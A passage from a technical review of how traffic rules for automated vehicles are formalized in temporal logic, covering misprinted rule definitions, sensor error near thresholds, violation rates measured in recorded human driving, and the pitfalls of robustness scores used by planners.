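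Thresholds for the same quantity can also differ between rules. Braking harder than 2 m/s² counts as abrupt on a motorway, but the ego vehicle must stop at a yellow light if braking at 4 m/s² is enough. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 48 m at 2 m/s² and 24 m at 4 m/s², so a driver 35 m from the junction could continue under the lower threshold but must stop under the higher one. The 4 m/s² figure may come from one of the several court decisions cited for the yellow-light rule.

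Thresholds sometimes replace a whole legal concept. At junctions, the ego vehicle "causes" another car to brake if that car is no more than 15 m behind it and slows by at least 1 m/s². The predicate is therefore true even when the following driver brakes for an unrelated reason, such as a cat, and false when a driver 20 m back brakes hard to avoid hitting the ego vehicle.

### The printed definition of unnecessary braking

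The misplaced arrow in the definition of "unnecessary braking" has larger consequences than a mislabelled car. With a_ego for the ego vehicle's acceleration, a_p for that of vehicle p, and "ahead(p)" for "p is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane", the printed definition is:

unnecessary_braking ⇔ a_ego < 0 ⇒ ( ¬∃p( ahead(p) ∧ a_ego < −2 ) ∨ ∃p( ahead(p) ∧ safe_distance(p) ∧ a_ego − a_p < −2 ) )

The symbol ∃p means "there is a vehicle p such that". R_G2 forbids unnecessary braking at every moment. The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B", so a car that follows R_G2 literally has to brake for the entire drive.

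The brackets cause a second problem. The first alternative should cover an ego vehicle that brakes abruptly with no vehicle ahead. As printed, the words "there is no vehicle" also apply to the condition on the ego vehicle's braking, so this alternative is true whenever the ego vehicle brakes gently. With both errors, the ego vehicle complies only while it brakes harder than 2 m/s² behind another vehicle.

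In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff replaced R_G2 with G2*, which places the implication sensibly. If the ego vehicle brakes abruptly, there must be a vehicle directly ahead that is closer than the safe distance or is braking comparably hard. A car that isn't braking satisfies this rule automatically.

The appendix gives a different reason for the change and doesn't mention the arrow. The old rule compared the two cars' accelerations, so it could classify gentle braking as a violation when the car ahead sped up. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² while the other car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the difference is 2.5 m/s², which exceeds the threshold of 2 m/s². G2* always allows braking at 1 m/s². The new rule also considers only the vehicle directly ahead, which removes the conflict with R_G1 after a cut-in.

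G2* also appears to contain a misprint. Gressenbuch and Althoff give each predicate a signed margin, which should be positive when the predicate is true. For "brakes abruptly", the table gives the margin as the acceleration minus the threshold of −2 m/s². As printed, a car braking at 5 m/s² gets −3 and doesn't count as braking abruptly, while a coasting car gets +2 and does. The appendix and the margin for relative braking both imply the opposite sign. The evaluation found unnecessary braking in only 0.02% of time steps, so the software presumably used the correct sign.

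Mistakes like these probably survive because readers mentally correct them. An engineer who knows the purpose of the rule reads the arrow as "and", but someone who programs the rule exactly as printed gets a different rule from the one the Munich group tested. A grammar check wouldn't catch the mistakes, since the faulty definitions are well formed. A very simple test would catch them, namely evaluating the predicate for a single car at constant speed on an empty road. Code generated from the definitions, as in the work of Rizaldi and colleagues, would match the paper, including its mistakes.

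### Maps, lanes and other cars

A program needs the exact lane boundaries and the outline of each vehicle to decide whether two vehicles are in the same lane. The motorway definition assigns a vehicle to every lane that its outline touches. If a car is 10 cm from the lane marking, a position error of 15 cm can put it in two lanes, and R_G1 then requires a safe distance to the vehicles ahead in both.

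No sensor on the ego vehicle can measure how hard another car is able to brake. The motorway study assumes 10.5 m/s² for every vehicle ahead, including loaded trucks. The computed distance is therefore longer than necessary behind most trucks, but too short behind a sports car that can brake at 12 m/s², where the ego vehicle would need 16.5 m. Rizaldi and colleagues envisage a recorder that also stores data about other road users, either from the ego vehicle's own observations or from vehicle-to-vehicle communication, though only communication could plausibly supply a braking limit.

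Some predicates depend on where vehicles will be in the future. The intersection study determines whether another vehicle is oncoming from its future position, and the motorway rule on entering traffic, R_I5, applies only if a vehicle on the ramp later reaches the main carriageway. A monitor can look up these future positions in a finished recording, but a vehicle on the road has to predict them, and a wrong prediction can lead it to apply the wrong rule.

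### Sensor error near a threshold

A small measurement error can flip a yes-or-no predicate when the true value is close to the threshold. Suppose the ego vehicle follows 11.5 m behind the vehicle ahead, the required gap is 11.1 m, and the measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. In any one snapshot, the monitor has a 24% chance of flagging the gap as too short.

The operator "always" makes this worse, because a single bad snapshot breaks the rule. If the errors in successive snapshots are independent, the car has a 7% chance of completing ten snapshots without a reported violation. This is an extreme case, because real errors tend to persist from one snapshot to the next and filtering reduces them.

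The required distance also depends on the measured speeds. At 30 m/s, underestimating the speed of the car ahead by 0.5 m/s adds 1.4 m to that distance.

Stopping at a stop sign raises the same difficulty. If the measured speed of a stationary car has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the measurement exceeds the 0.1 m/s tolerance in about 5% of snapshots. Over thirty snapshots with independent errors, a perfect three-second stop is counted as a stop only about a quarter of the time. With the motorway tolerance of 0.01 m/s, it would almost never be counted.

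Measurement errors can also excuse the ego vehicle. The definition of a cut-in has no minimum angle, so if a car straddles the lane marking and drives almost straight, noise in its measured heading can trigger repeated cut-ins. The three-second allowance could then keep restarting as long as the car stays on the marking.

A predicate can instead have a probability of being true. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, which isn't about driving, treats each measured value as if it contained random noise. In its worked example, the probability that a predicate holds is 0.5 at the threshold, changes linearly for half a unit on either side, and is 0 or 1 beyond that. If the unit is metres, the car at 11.5 m would have a 0.86 probability of keeping a safe distance.

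This avoids sudden flips, but the width of the band is another threshold that someone has to choose. The method also multiplies the probabilities of different predicates, which assumes that their errors are independent. In traffic they often aren't. For example, an error in a car's lateral position affects both "in the same lane" and "cutting in".

### Learning predicates and formulas from data

Hand-picked thresholds are hard to justify, but existing work on traffic rules mostly uses recordings to learn something other than thresholds. For example, *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) presents a way to estimate how firmly a predicate is true or false without hand-tuned formulas. The method simulates 1,000 possible trajectories of the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds and counts how often the predicate keeps its current value. A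 statistical model, trained on up to 10,000 examples per predicate from highD, then estimates the result in less than 5 ms on average.

The thresholds do not change, because the simulation checks each trajectory against the existing yes-or-no definition. Lin and colleagues report that the model classifies predicates as true or false with average precision and recall of 0.9999. But its inputs include the correct yes-or-no value, so these scores are weak evidence that a model could learn a predicate without being given that value.

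Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks on highD to predict up to four seconds ahead whether a driver would break a rule. Here too, the rules are fixed and the networks learn how drivers behave. Predictions of unnecessary braking failed beyond about two seconds, partly because the rule covers exactly the cases where there is no apparent reason to brake.

Specification mining goes further and learns the formula itself. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) cites autonomous driving as one motivation. Safety properties often involve quantities that a vehicle can't observe while it drives, such as the braking limit of the car ahead. The paper's monitors are short STL formulas that predict a violation of such a property from sensor data the vehicle does have. They are learned from simulator data, in which violations may be rare.

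An engineer can read a mined formula and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network. But the formula predicts violations of a safety property that someone has already written down, so it is connected to the StVO only if that property is.

A simpler method starts with a handwritten formula, leaves one number open and picks the strictest value that all the recorded drives satisfy. Using it to set a legal threshold assumes that the recorded drivers obeyed the law. If some of them tailgated, the fitted safe distance shrinks until their gaps comply. Removing the tailgaters first would require a definition of tailgating, which the threshold was supposed to provide.

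Recordings and tests are more useful for setting parameters that describe the vehicle or the road, such as sensor noise, the ego vehicle's reaction time and its braking on a wet surface, but they can't establish how long a stop must last. If a standstill threshold were fitted to drivers who roll through stop signs at walking pace, it would classify rolling as stopping.

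## Checking the formulas against recorded human driving

A monitor can check human drivers as well as automated vehicles. Researchers run it over recorded traffic, treat each recorded vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, and count how many break each rule. The count depends on both how lawfully people drive and how well the formula matches the law.

Esterle and colleagues checked their rules against recorded driving partly to find bad formulas. The check exposed errors in the predicates, which they corrected over several rounds. They suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably indicates a mistake in the formalization. This test catches formulas that are far too strict but not ones that are too lenient, because those produce few violations and so give no reason to re-examine them.

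### Motorway traffic in highD

In their motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight rules on more than 2,500 vehicles. They left out R_I5, the rule about entering traffic, because the highD recordings they used contain no access ramps.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Safe distance (R_G1) | 62.92% |
| No unnecessary braking (R_G2) | 94.93% |
| Speed limits (R_G3) | 77.92% |
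| Traffic flow (R_G4) | 99.79% |
| No stopping (R_I1) | 100% |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left (R_I2) | 99.17% |
| No U-turns or reversing (R_I3) | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion (R_I4) | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

A vehicle fails a rule if it violates that rule in even one snapshot. Each trajectory lasts only several seconds, and a longer one would give the driver more chances to fail. Over an hour's drive, the share of vehicles that obeyed all eight rules would presumably be close to zero.

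The figures near 100% are weak evidence that the formulas are right. No vehicle stopped, turned round or reversed. R_I4 applies only in congestion or slow-moving traffic, which did not occur, so every vehicle satisfied it vacuously. Maierhofer and colleagues reasonably conclude that these rules raise no false alarms, but the recordings can't show whether the rules would detect a real violation. The 99.17% for R_I2 includes vehicles in the leftmost lane, which have no vehicles on their left to pass. The 99.79% for traffic flow partly reflects the generous 15 m/s tolerance.

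### What the joint figure implies

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 37.08 + 5.07 + 22.08 + 0.21 + 0.83 = 65.27%. If no vehicle had broken two rules, 34.7% would have kept all of them. If violations of different rules were independent, the share would be the product of the compliance rates:

0.6292 · 0.9493 · 0.7792 · 0.9979 · 0.9917 ≈ 46.1%

The actual share of vehicles that broke no rule, 36.56%, is close to the minimum, so few vehicles broke more than one rule. Since 63.44% broke at least one, at most 65.27 − 63.44 = 1.83% broke more than one, or about 46 vehicles in 2,500.

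This limit implies that at most 8% of the vehicles that broke the speed rule also followed too closely, compared with at least 45% of the vehicles that kept the speed rule. Drivers broke the speed and following-distance rules more often than any others.

Trucks could produce this pattern. The speed rule, R_G3, includes the 80 km/h cap for trucks, with no tolerance. Speed limiters on heavy trucks in the EU allow up to 90 km/h, so a truck cruising at 85 km/h breaks the rule in every snapshot. At that speed, R_G1 requires a gap of only 8.4 m behind an equally fast vehicle, and few truck drivers follow that closely. If a fifth of the vehicles were trucks doing 85 km/h, they would account for 20 of the 22 percentage points of speeding.

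The study gives no breakdown by vehicle type, so this remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that a driver stuck behind a slower vehicle may follow too closely but can't speed. It may also be that most of the tailgating occurs in busy recordings and most of the speeding in quiet ones.

If trucks do explain the pattern, some of them were probably also breaking the law on following distance. Section 4(3) of the StVO requires trucks over 3.5 tonnes to stay at least 50 m behind the vehicle ahead on motorways when they drive faster than 50 km/h. R_G1 formalizes only section 4(1), so a truck driving 10 m behind another at 85 km/h satisfies it.

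### Who followed too closely

When both vehicles drive at the same speed, R_G1 requires a far shorter following distance than the one below which drivers are fined, so a driver who breaks the rule is very likely breaking the law too.

The rule is much stricter when the ego vehicle is closing in on a slower one. Suppose a car at 130 km/h pulls out to pass a truck at 85 km/h, where the required gap is 49 m. The car touches the lane marking 75 m behind the truck and takes 2.5 seconds to cross it completely, by which time the gap has shrunk to 44 m. The monitor reports a violation because it counts the car as being in the truck's lane until its whole body has left. Yet 44 m is still above the 32.5 m below which fines start at that speed.

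Short recordings also cause false alarms, because the monitor can't apply the three-second allowance for a cut-in that happened before the recording began. In the first three seconds of a ten-second trajectory, a driver who is correctly dropping back from a car that has just cut in may therefore be flagged for tailgating.

The published 37% mixes these cases in unknown proportions, and R_G1 also misses many drivers whom the police could fine, so the share of drivers who broke section 4(1) could be higher or lower than 37%.

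The measured rate of unnecessary braking can depend heavily on how the rule is worded. In highD, 5.07% of vehicles violated the original R_G2, while Gressenbuch and Althoff found violations of the revised G2* in 0.02% of time steps. Some of the difference comes from counting time steps instead of vehicles. But if a trajectory lasts ten seconds and each violation half a second, 0.02% of time steps corresponds to only about 0.4% of vehicles, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the revision.

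Gressenbuch and Althoff also removed many lawful examples from their training data until violations made up 40%, because a neural network learns poorly from very rare events. The 40% therefore does not measure how often drivers break the rules.

### Stop signs in inD

At the two inD junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues found that almost all vehicles obeyed the priority rule and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule, R-IN1.

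That 90% covers all vehicles, most of which never passed the stop sign. A driver on the priority road satisfies R-IN1 vacuously, because the rule applies only to drivers who pass the sign. If v is the share of all vehicles that broke the rule and s is the share that passed the sign, compliance among the drivers who had to stop is 1 − v/s.

| Share of vehicles that passed the stop sign | Compliance among those vehicles |
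|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12% | 17% |

The study doesn't report what share of vehicles passed the sign, but most did not, so the share must be below 50%. This means that fewer than about 80% of the drivers who faced the duty fulfilled it as the formula defines it, and the real figure could be far lower.

Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to drivers who rolled past the line at low speed. Others stopped on the line or shortly after it. Rolling through breaks the StVO no matter how long a stop has to last, so the three-second requirement is probably not the main cause. The paper doesn't list each driver's lowest speed and stopping time, so it is unclear how slowly the drivers rolled or how many stopped properly for only one or two seconds.

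A roadside count avoids the denominator problem because the observer stands at the sign and counts only the drivers who reach it. But an observer who sorts drivers by eye into full stops, rolling stops and drive-throughs can't apply a tolerance of 0.1 m/s. A brief full stop would also count as compliance at the roadside but as a violation under R-IN1. The two methods could therefore give different rates for the same drivers, and comparing them would require using the same definition of a stop for both.

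The same paper reports that about 18% of vehicles in the SUMO simulations broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The simulations used randomly behaving road users and random light cycles, so the result isn't evidence about human drivers.

### Rates per vehicle, per second and per situation

Esterle and colleagues tested their LTL rules on a merging scene in Germany and a motorway merge in China. Both came from INTERACTION, a dataset that focuses on dense traffic in which drivers have to react to one another. Drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time in the German scene and about 4% in the Chinese one.

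The German figure can't be compared with the 37% from highD, because one is a share of time and the other a share of vehicles. If every driver followed too closely for one second in ten, the violation rate would be 10% by time and 100% by vehicle. Lin and colleagues show a real case from highD, in which a driver breaks the safe-distance rule only in the last three of about thirty time steps. That driver counts as a violator when the rate is measured by vehicle, despite complying for about 90% of the drive.

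Esterle and colleagues also used a longer reaction time of one second, more than three times the value in the motorway study. They found many more violations than Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff had in earlier work, and they attribute this to the reaction time, which the earlier calculation did not include. Including it can increase the number of violations even if the driving is the same.

The denominator matters even more for lane changes. The rule requires a safe distance to the vehicle behind when the ego vehicle crosses a lane boundary. Violations are negligible when averaged over the whole recording, because cars rarely change lanes. But if we count only the times when the "if" part of the rule is true, roughly one lane change in four leaves too little room, in both countries. The second figure is the useful one for a designer who wants to know how people change lanes.

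About 1% of vehicles in the German scene and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the zipper merge rule. These are shares of all vehicles, including any that never had to let someone in. The violation rate among drivers who did have to let someone in may be much higher.

Chinese drivers overtook without the 10 km/h speed advantage more often than German drivers, but the formula takes that threshold from a German court ruling. Esterle and colleagues mention different regulations, local interpretations and traffic conditions as possible explanations. Until someone separates these, the comparison measures only how closely Chinese drivers follow the German ruling.

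### Chinese law on Chinese roads

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, formalized Chinese traffic law in MTL and tested the formulas on Chinese recordings. They used AD4CHE, which includes congested sections, for motorways and SIND, recorded at a junction with traffic lights, for intersections. Their monitor is designed to run inside a vehicle, where it can read the driving system's decisions. Recordings don't include these decisions, so the software had to infer them, for example by treating a sideways speed above 0.25 m/s as a decision to change lanes. If an inference is wrong, the monitor can apply the wrong rule to the driver.

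In a 290-second motorway segment, the most common violations concerned speed limits and following distance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to congestion, in which drivers could hardly reach the minimum speed. In one of their examples, a car travels at 58 km/h in the innermost lane, where the minimum is 110 km/h. If the traffic ahead prevents a driver from going faster, the driver cannot satisfy the formula, and it would be unreasonable to call them a lawbreaker. Yu and colleagues propose a later module that cancels violations of non-mandatory rules according to the surrounding traffic.

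In another example, the Chinese monitor flags a car driving at 70 km/h as far too close when it follows at 8.12 m. The Munich formula would require only 6.8 m behind an equally fast vehicle, so the same driver would comply. The verdicts differ because the researchers formalized different laws on following distance and chose different assumptions.

Lane-changing violations were rarer, but some of the thresholds were based on the recorded driving itself. Yu and colleagues set the maximum time on a lane marking at 6 seconds because 99.92% of the lane changes in the dataset took no longer, so at most 0.08% of them could break the limit. They chose the minimum gap to a following car, 14 m, by examining how much room drivers left and how hard the car behind then braked. Esterle and colleagues derived their required gap from braking distances, and a quarter of lane changes violated it. The roads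 and speeds also differed, but the fitted thresholds probably explain part of the difference in violation rates.

At the intersection, many vehicles broke a rule about staying in a "virtual lane", an imaginary path through the junction. The software drew the path as a circular arc and allowed no deviation from it. Yu and colleagues attribute the high violation rate to this.

They also report that all the traffic-light violations counted there were yellow-light running, and suggest that Chinese drivers comply more when violations are dangerous and severely punished. But one of the violations they illustrate from the same twenty-minute segment is a car crossing the stop line on red. Even if the reports were consistent, data from one junction with no comparison site couldn't show that punishment caused the difference in compliance.

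### Interpreting a violation

When a monitor flags a human driver, the driver may have broken the law, the formula may misstate the law, or the formula may have the right structure but a badly chosen threshold. The cases above include examples of each.

| Flagged behaviour | Most plausible explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Following at 10 m at a steady 108 km/h | The driver broke the law | The gap is less than half the distance at which fines start |
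| Rolling past a stop line | The driver broke the law | The StVO requires a stop, however short |
| Pulling out to pass a truck 44 m ahead | The formula misstates the law | It ignores that the car is leaving the lane |
| Driving at 58 km/h in a jam | The formula misstates the law | It has no exception for traffic that prevents a higher speed |
| Driving a truck at 81 km/h | The threshold is off | German speed checks deduct 3 km/h at such speeds |
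| Stopping for two seconds at a stop sign | The threshold is off | The StVO sets no duration |
| Leaving an ideal arc inside a junction | The threshold is off | The rule allows no deviation |

Some of these are debatable. A truck at 81 km/h exceeds the limit, and the deduction only allows for measurement error. Whether a monitor should apply the same deduction depends on whether it is meant to describe the law or predict a fine.

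Researchers could start to separate the explanations more systematically by varying each threshold. If most stop-sign violations disappear when the required stop is shortened from three seconds to one, the three-second requirement explains them. If the violations remain even when the formula counts walking pace as stopped, the drivers didn't stop.

A next step could be to group the violations by situation and vehicle type. Real lawbreaking should occur in many kinds of traffic, though not evenly, so if violations of the safe-distance rule occur mainly during lane changes, the formula probably lacks an exception. For the speed rule, counting cars and trucks separately would settle the question about the 80 km/h cap.

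The most direct test is to have lawyers or traffic police judge a random sample of drives without seeing the monitor's results. The sample must include drives the monitor accepted, or the test would miss rules that are too lenient. A hundred flagged drives would be enough to estimate the share that are real offences to within about ten percentage points. Lawyers advised Maierhofer and colleagues on the rules, but neither of their papers reports a legal review of the flagged drives. Esterle and colleagues list the search for false positives and false negatives as future work.

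Police records can't replace such a review, because a large proportion of violations remains undetected, according to *Construction of a Safety Performance Indicator*, a German report on deviant traffic behaviour. The report's overall indicator is the unweighted average of ten measures, one for each type of violation. The "all eight rules" figure from highD is similar, since a single snapshot of mild speeding counts as much as a long stretch of tailgating. Both avoid hand-tuned weights, but treating different offences as equal is also a judgement about their importance.

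### Driving lawfully among drivers who don't

A car trained or constrained to follow these formulas would drive differently from most people in the recordings. Lin and colleagues added robustness for the distance, braking and speed rules to a planner's cost function and compared its trajectories with those of human drivers in 100 highD scenarios. 88.23% of the planned trajectories had higher robustness than the human ones under their simulation-based measure, compared with 53.95% under the older measure. Some advantage was to be expected, because the planner was optimizing the same score they used for the comparison. The other drivers in a replayed recording also can't react to the planned car, for example by moving into the gap it leaves.

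In real traffic, other cars would cut into the gap. Each time one does and then keeps the same gap to the vehicle ahead, the ego vehicle falls back by one gap and one car length. At 108 km/h, that is about 16 m with the 11.1 m gap from the motorway study, or 37 m with a reaction time of one second. Twenty cut-ins would delay the ego vehicle by 11 or 25 seconds. Being cut off may be unpleasant for passengers, but it would hardly stop the car from making progress.

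Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not disrupt traffic flow, because automated vehicles react faster than people. This is plausible for following distance, where a faster reaction reduces the required gap. Faster reactions don't help with speed limits or stop signs. A truck that keeps to 80 km/h will still hold up faster trucks behind it. A car that stops for three seconds at a stop line may surprise a driver behind who expected it to roll through, as Tesla's cars did for a time.

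Yu and colleagues write that automated vehicles must follow traffic laws strictly and in the same way as human drivers, or people will misunderstand and distrust them. But the researchers' own recordings suggest that a vehicle often can't do both. Where drivers roll through stop signs, a car that obeys the law by stopping does something they don't expect. A formula can specify the lawful behaviour, but not how to weigh it against predictability.

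The violation rates also matter for predicting other road users. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out that such predictions rely heavily on the assumption that others obey the rules, which puts an automated vehicle in a critical situation when someone doesn't. Many systems drop the assumption only after observing a violation. That may be early enough for speeding, but it can be too late when another driver runs a red light. A car that stops at every stop sign still needs an estimate of how many drivers on the other approaches will do the same, and the 90% from inD would be the wrong estimate.

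## Measuring how far a rule is kept or broken

With STL robustness, a planner or a learning algorithm can distinguish a gap that is 10 cm too short from a near-collision. The standard definition comes from a 2010 paper by Donzé and Maler, which Lin and colleagues use. Software starts with the predicates and works outwards through the formula:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Predicate "x is greater than c" | The margin, x − c |
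| not A | The robustness of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| if A then B | The larger of "not A" and B |
| always A | The smallest value of A over the period |
| eventually A | The largest value of A over the period |

The past-time operator "once" works like "eventually", but over earlier snapshots. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. If the result is exactly zero, the trajectory is on the boundary between the two.

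As an example, R_G1 without its cut-in allowance requires the gap to exceed the safe distance whenever the ego vehicle is in the other vehicle's lane. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s behind a car driving at 28 m/s. The motorway study's parameters give a safe distance of 16.7 m at these speeds. The ego vehicle closes the gap by 2 m every second and moves into the left lane to overtake. The margin for "in the same lane" is how far its body still extends into the old lane.

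| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 18 m | 16 m | 14 m | 12 m |
| Margin for "keeps a safe distance" | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| Margin for "in the same lane" | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Robustness of "if in the same lane, then safe distance" | 3.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the last row, so the manoeuvre scores −0.7.

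*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness*, a 2016 paper, describes robustness as how much a signal can change before the verdict changes. In the example, the rule would be kept if all the margins shifted by a little over 0.7 m in the car's favour. At three seconds, the gap is 2.7 m too short but the score is only −0.6, because moving another 0.6 m to the left would end the duty to keep a distance, and the definition uses the smaller of the two changes.

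### Units as weights

All the margins in that example are in metres. Suppose instead that a formula requires the ego vehicle to stay below the speed limit and keep a safe distance. If the vehicle is 1.3 m/s below the limit and 3 m beyond the safe distance, the minimum is 1.3, so speed determines the score. If speed is measured in km/h, its margin becomes 4.7 and the minimum is 3, so distance determines the score.

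| | Speed in m/s | Speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules kept, by 1.3 m/s and 3 m | 1.3 (speed) | 3 (distance) |
| Both rules broken, by the same amounts | −3 (distance) | −4.7 (speed) |

Changing the unit multiplies the speed margin by 3.6, just as a weight would. A larger weight always makes a term count more in an additive reward, but here it makes speed count less when both rules are kept and more when both are broken. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the margin's sign, so the change doesn't affect whether the rules count as kept. But the score that a planner tries to raise now depends on the choice of unit, which has nothing to do with traffic law.

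*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the scale problem, which arises when a rule combines quantities of very different sizes. The paper studies falsification, in which software searches for inputs that make a system break its specification. One example requires a car to drive faster than 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can run into the thousands while the speed margin stays in the tens, so the speed has little effect on the search. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour raises the threshold to 240,000 and makes the imbalance worse.

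They address this by not combining the margins. Their algorithm selects one part of the formula at a time and measures its progress against that part's earlier scores. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference. This method works well for finding violations, but a planner choosing between two trajectories still needs a way to compare them.

### Normalization

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that a score combining different units has no direct physical meaning. They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. This makes the margins dimensionless, but someone has to choose the ranges.

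If the maximum speed is 50 m/s and the sensor range is 200 m, the speed margin becomes 1.3/50 = 0.026 and the distance margin becomes 3/200 = 0.015, so distance sets the minimum. If the sensor range is only 100 m, the distance margin becomes 0.030 and speed sets the minimum. Changing the sensor range can therefore change which traffic rule determines the minimum, even if the car drives exactly the same way.

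Dividing each margin by its own threshold treats driving 10% over the speed limit as equal to falling 10% short of the safe distance. With a limit of 130 km/h, this equates 13 km/h of speeding with a gap that may be little more than a metre too short. The method also fails for small thresholds. A car that crosses a stop line at 8 m/s exceeds the 0.1 m/s standstill tolerance by 79 times the threshold, so the stop sign violation would outweigh almost everything else.

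Normalization can even change which of two drives ranks closer to violating the same formula. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales robustness to between 0 and 1, using a fixed range for each signal. The range for the whole formula depends on which part of it determines the score, so two drives can be scaled by different ranges, and the one with the lower scaled score may not be closer to a violation in absolute terms.

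Gressenbuch and Althoff used hand-set constants to keep the margins of the German motorway predicates between −1 and 1. For "in the same lane", the constant must be large enough to cover vehicles several lanes apart. In Lin and colleagues' sample of 1,000 data points from highD, the resulting scores for this predicate spanned only 0.47 out of a possible 2, and most were close to zero. Scores this small tend to determine the minimum across conditions when every condition holds, and to have no effect on it when several fail.

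### The worst moment and the worst rule

A minimum depends only on its smallest entry. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) distinguish two effects of this in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*. The score depends on a single moment (locality), and one part of a formula can keep the others from affecting the score (masking).

Locality can remove the incentive to correct a mistake. If a planner takes over when the car is already 2 m too close to the vehicle ahead, no trajectory can score better than −2 under "always". A car that drops back within a second and one that stays 2 m too close for the next minute both score −2. Masking has the same effect across rules. If the distance rule is at −2, speeding by 1 m/s doesn't lower the combined score, because that score is the minimum across rules and −1 is above −2.

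The minimum is also awkward for planners that use gradients, which show how the score changes with small changes to the trajectory. Its gradient depends only on the worst snapshot. When another snapshot becomes the worst, the gradient can jump, and the optimizer may switch back and forth between the two.

A planner can avoid gradients by using binary variables to represent which entry is the smallest or largest. But Halder, Kiltz and colleagues note in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) that the computation then grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Their planner samples trajectories instead, which works with any robustness measure. Sampling doesn't help with locality or masking, because both come from the robustness measure.

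Some scores also stop growing while a serious violation is still getting worse. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated driving, measures how far a vehicle has left the drivable area by how much of its body is outside. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, this reaches 8.1 m² when the whole car is off the road and stays there however much farther the car goes. The benchmark therefore adds the square of the car's distance to the road, so a car 1 m away scores 9.1 and one 50 m away scores 2,508. Both terms are in square metres, so adding them makes physical sense, but giving them equal weight is still a choice.

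### The score of a rule that does not apply

A rule that never applies is satisfied vacuously, but it still gets a score. In the overtaking example, at four seconds the car is 12 m behind the other vehicle and has left that vehicle's lane. It scores 0.6, its distance from that lane. Moving further left would raise the score, even though this has nothing to do with keeping a safe distance.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a car must drive faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. A stationary car idling at 1,000 revolutions scores 3,000, because its engine is 3,000 below that threshold. A car at 4,100 revolutions and a speed of 60 scores only 40, because it is 40 above the required speed. A planner that maximizes this score would therefore keep the engine slow rather than drive fast. The score rewards avoiding the situation in which the rule applies more than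 doing what the rule requires. This isn't always wrong, since a careful driver also avoids situations in which a rule is hard to keep.

Conditions without a natural margin are also difficult to score. The map either shows a stop sign or it doesn't, so the designer has to choose arbitrary values, such as 1 for true and −1 for false. The stop-sign formula then takes the larger of −1 and the margin for standing still. The car that rolls over the line at 0.5 m/s scores −0.4, but one that drives through at 8 m/s scores −1 instead of −7.9, because the arbitrary −1 limits how low the score can go.

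An infinite value removes this limit, but it also gives a road without stop signs an infinitely good score. The distance rule behaves similarly on an empty road, where there is no gap to measure. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) allows for a finite maximum. In a driving reward, that maximum would determine how much an empty road is rewarded compared with a well-kept gap.

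### Smooth approximations

One common repair replaces the minimum with a smooth function that stays close to it:

softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −(1/k) · ln( e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ) )

With k = 1, the margins 1.3 and 3 give 1.13 instead of the true minimum, 1.3. Both margins affect the result and its gradient, although the smaller one dominates. A larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum.

Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025) show in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that this function always underestimates the minimum of two or more values. If all n values are equal, the error is ln(n)/k. Suppose a car keeps exactly 3 m more than the required distance for 30 seconds, recorded ten times per second. With k = 1, its score is 3 − ln(300) = −2.7, which looks like a violation. If the same drive is recorded 25 times per second,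 it scores −3.6.

With k = 10, the score at ten snapshots per second is a more reasonable 2.4. But the exponentials grow quickly as k rises, which makes the calculation numerically unstable. The effect of k also depends on the unit. If the margins are in centimetres, k = 1 gives 294 cm, an error of less than 6 cm.

Underestimating is safer than overestimating. Combined with a similar formula for the maximum, this formula produces a score that is positive only if the trajectory satisfies the rule. However, a planner that requires a positive score may reject lawful trajectories. An older variant also uses exponentials for the maximum but overestimates it, so it can give a positive score to a trajectory that breaks the rule.

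Han and colleagues avoid the approximation. A minimum is at least δ exactly when every entry is at least δ, so they replace it with one smooth condition per entry. For a maximum, the optimizer must find non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the entries at least δ. An average can't exceed its largest entry, so this introduces no error, and there is no k to tune. The number of added variables is proportional to the size of the formula when written out for every snapshot. In most of their tests, the method took about as long as the approximation and found better solutions.

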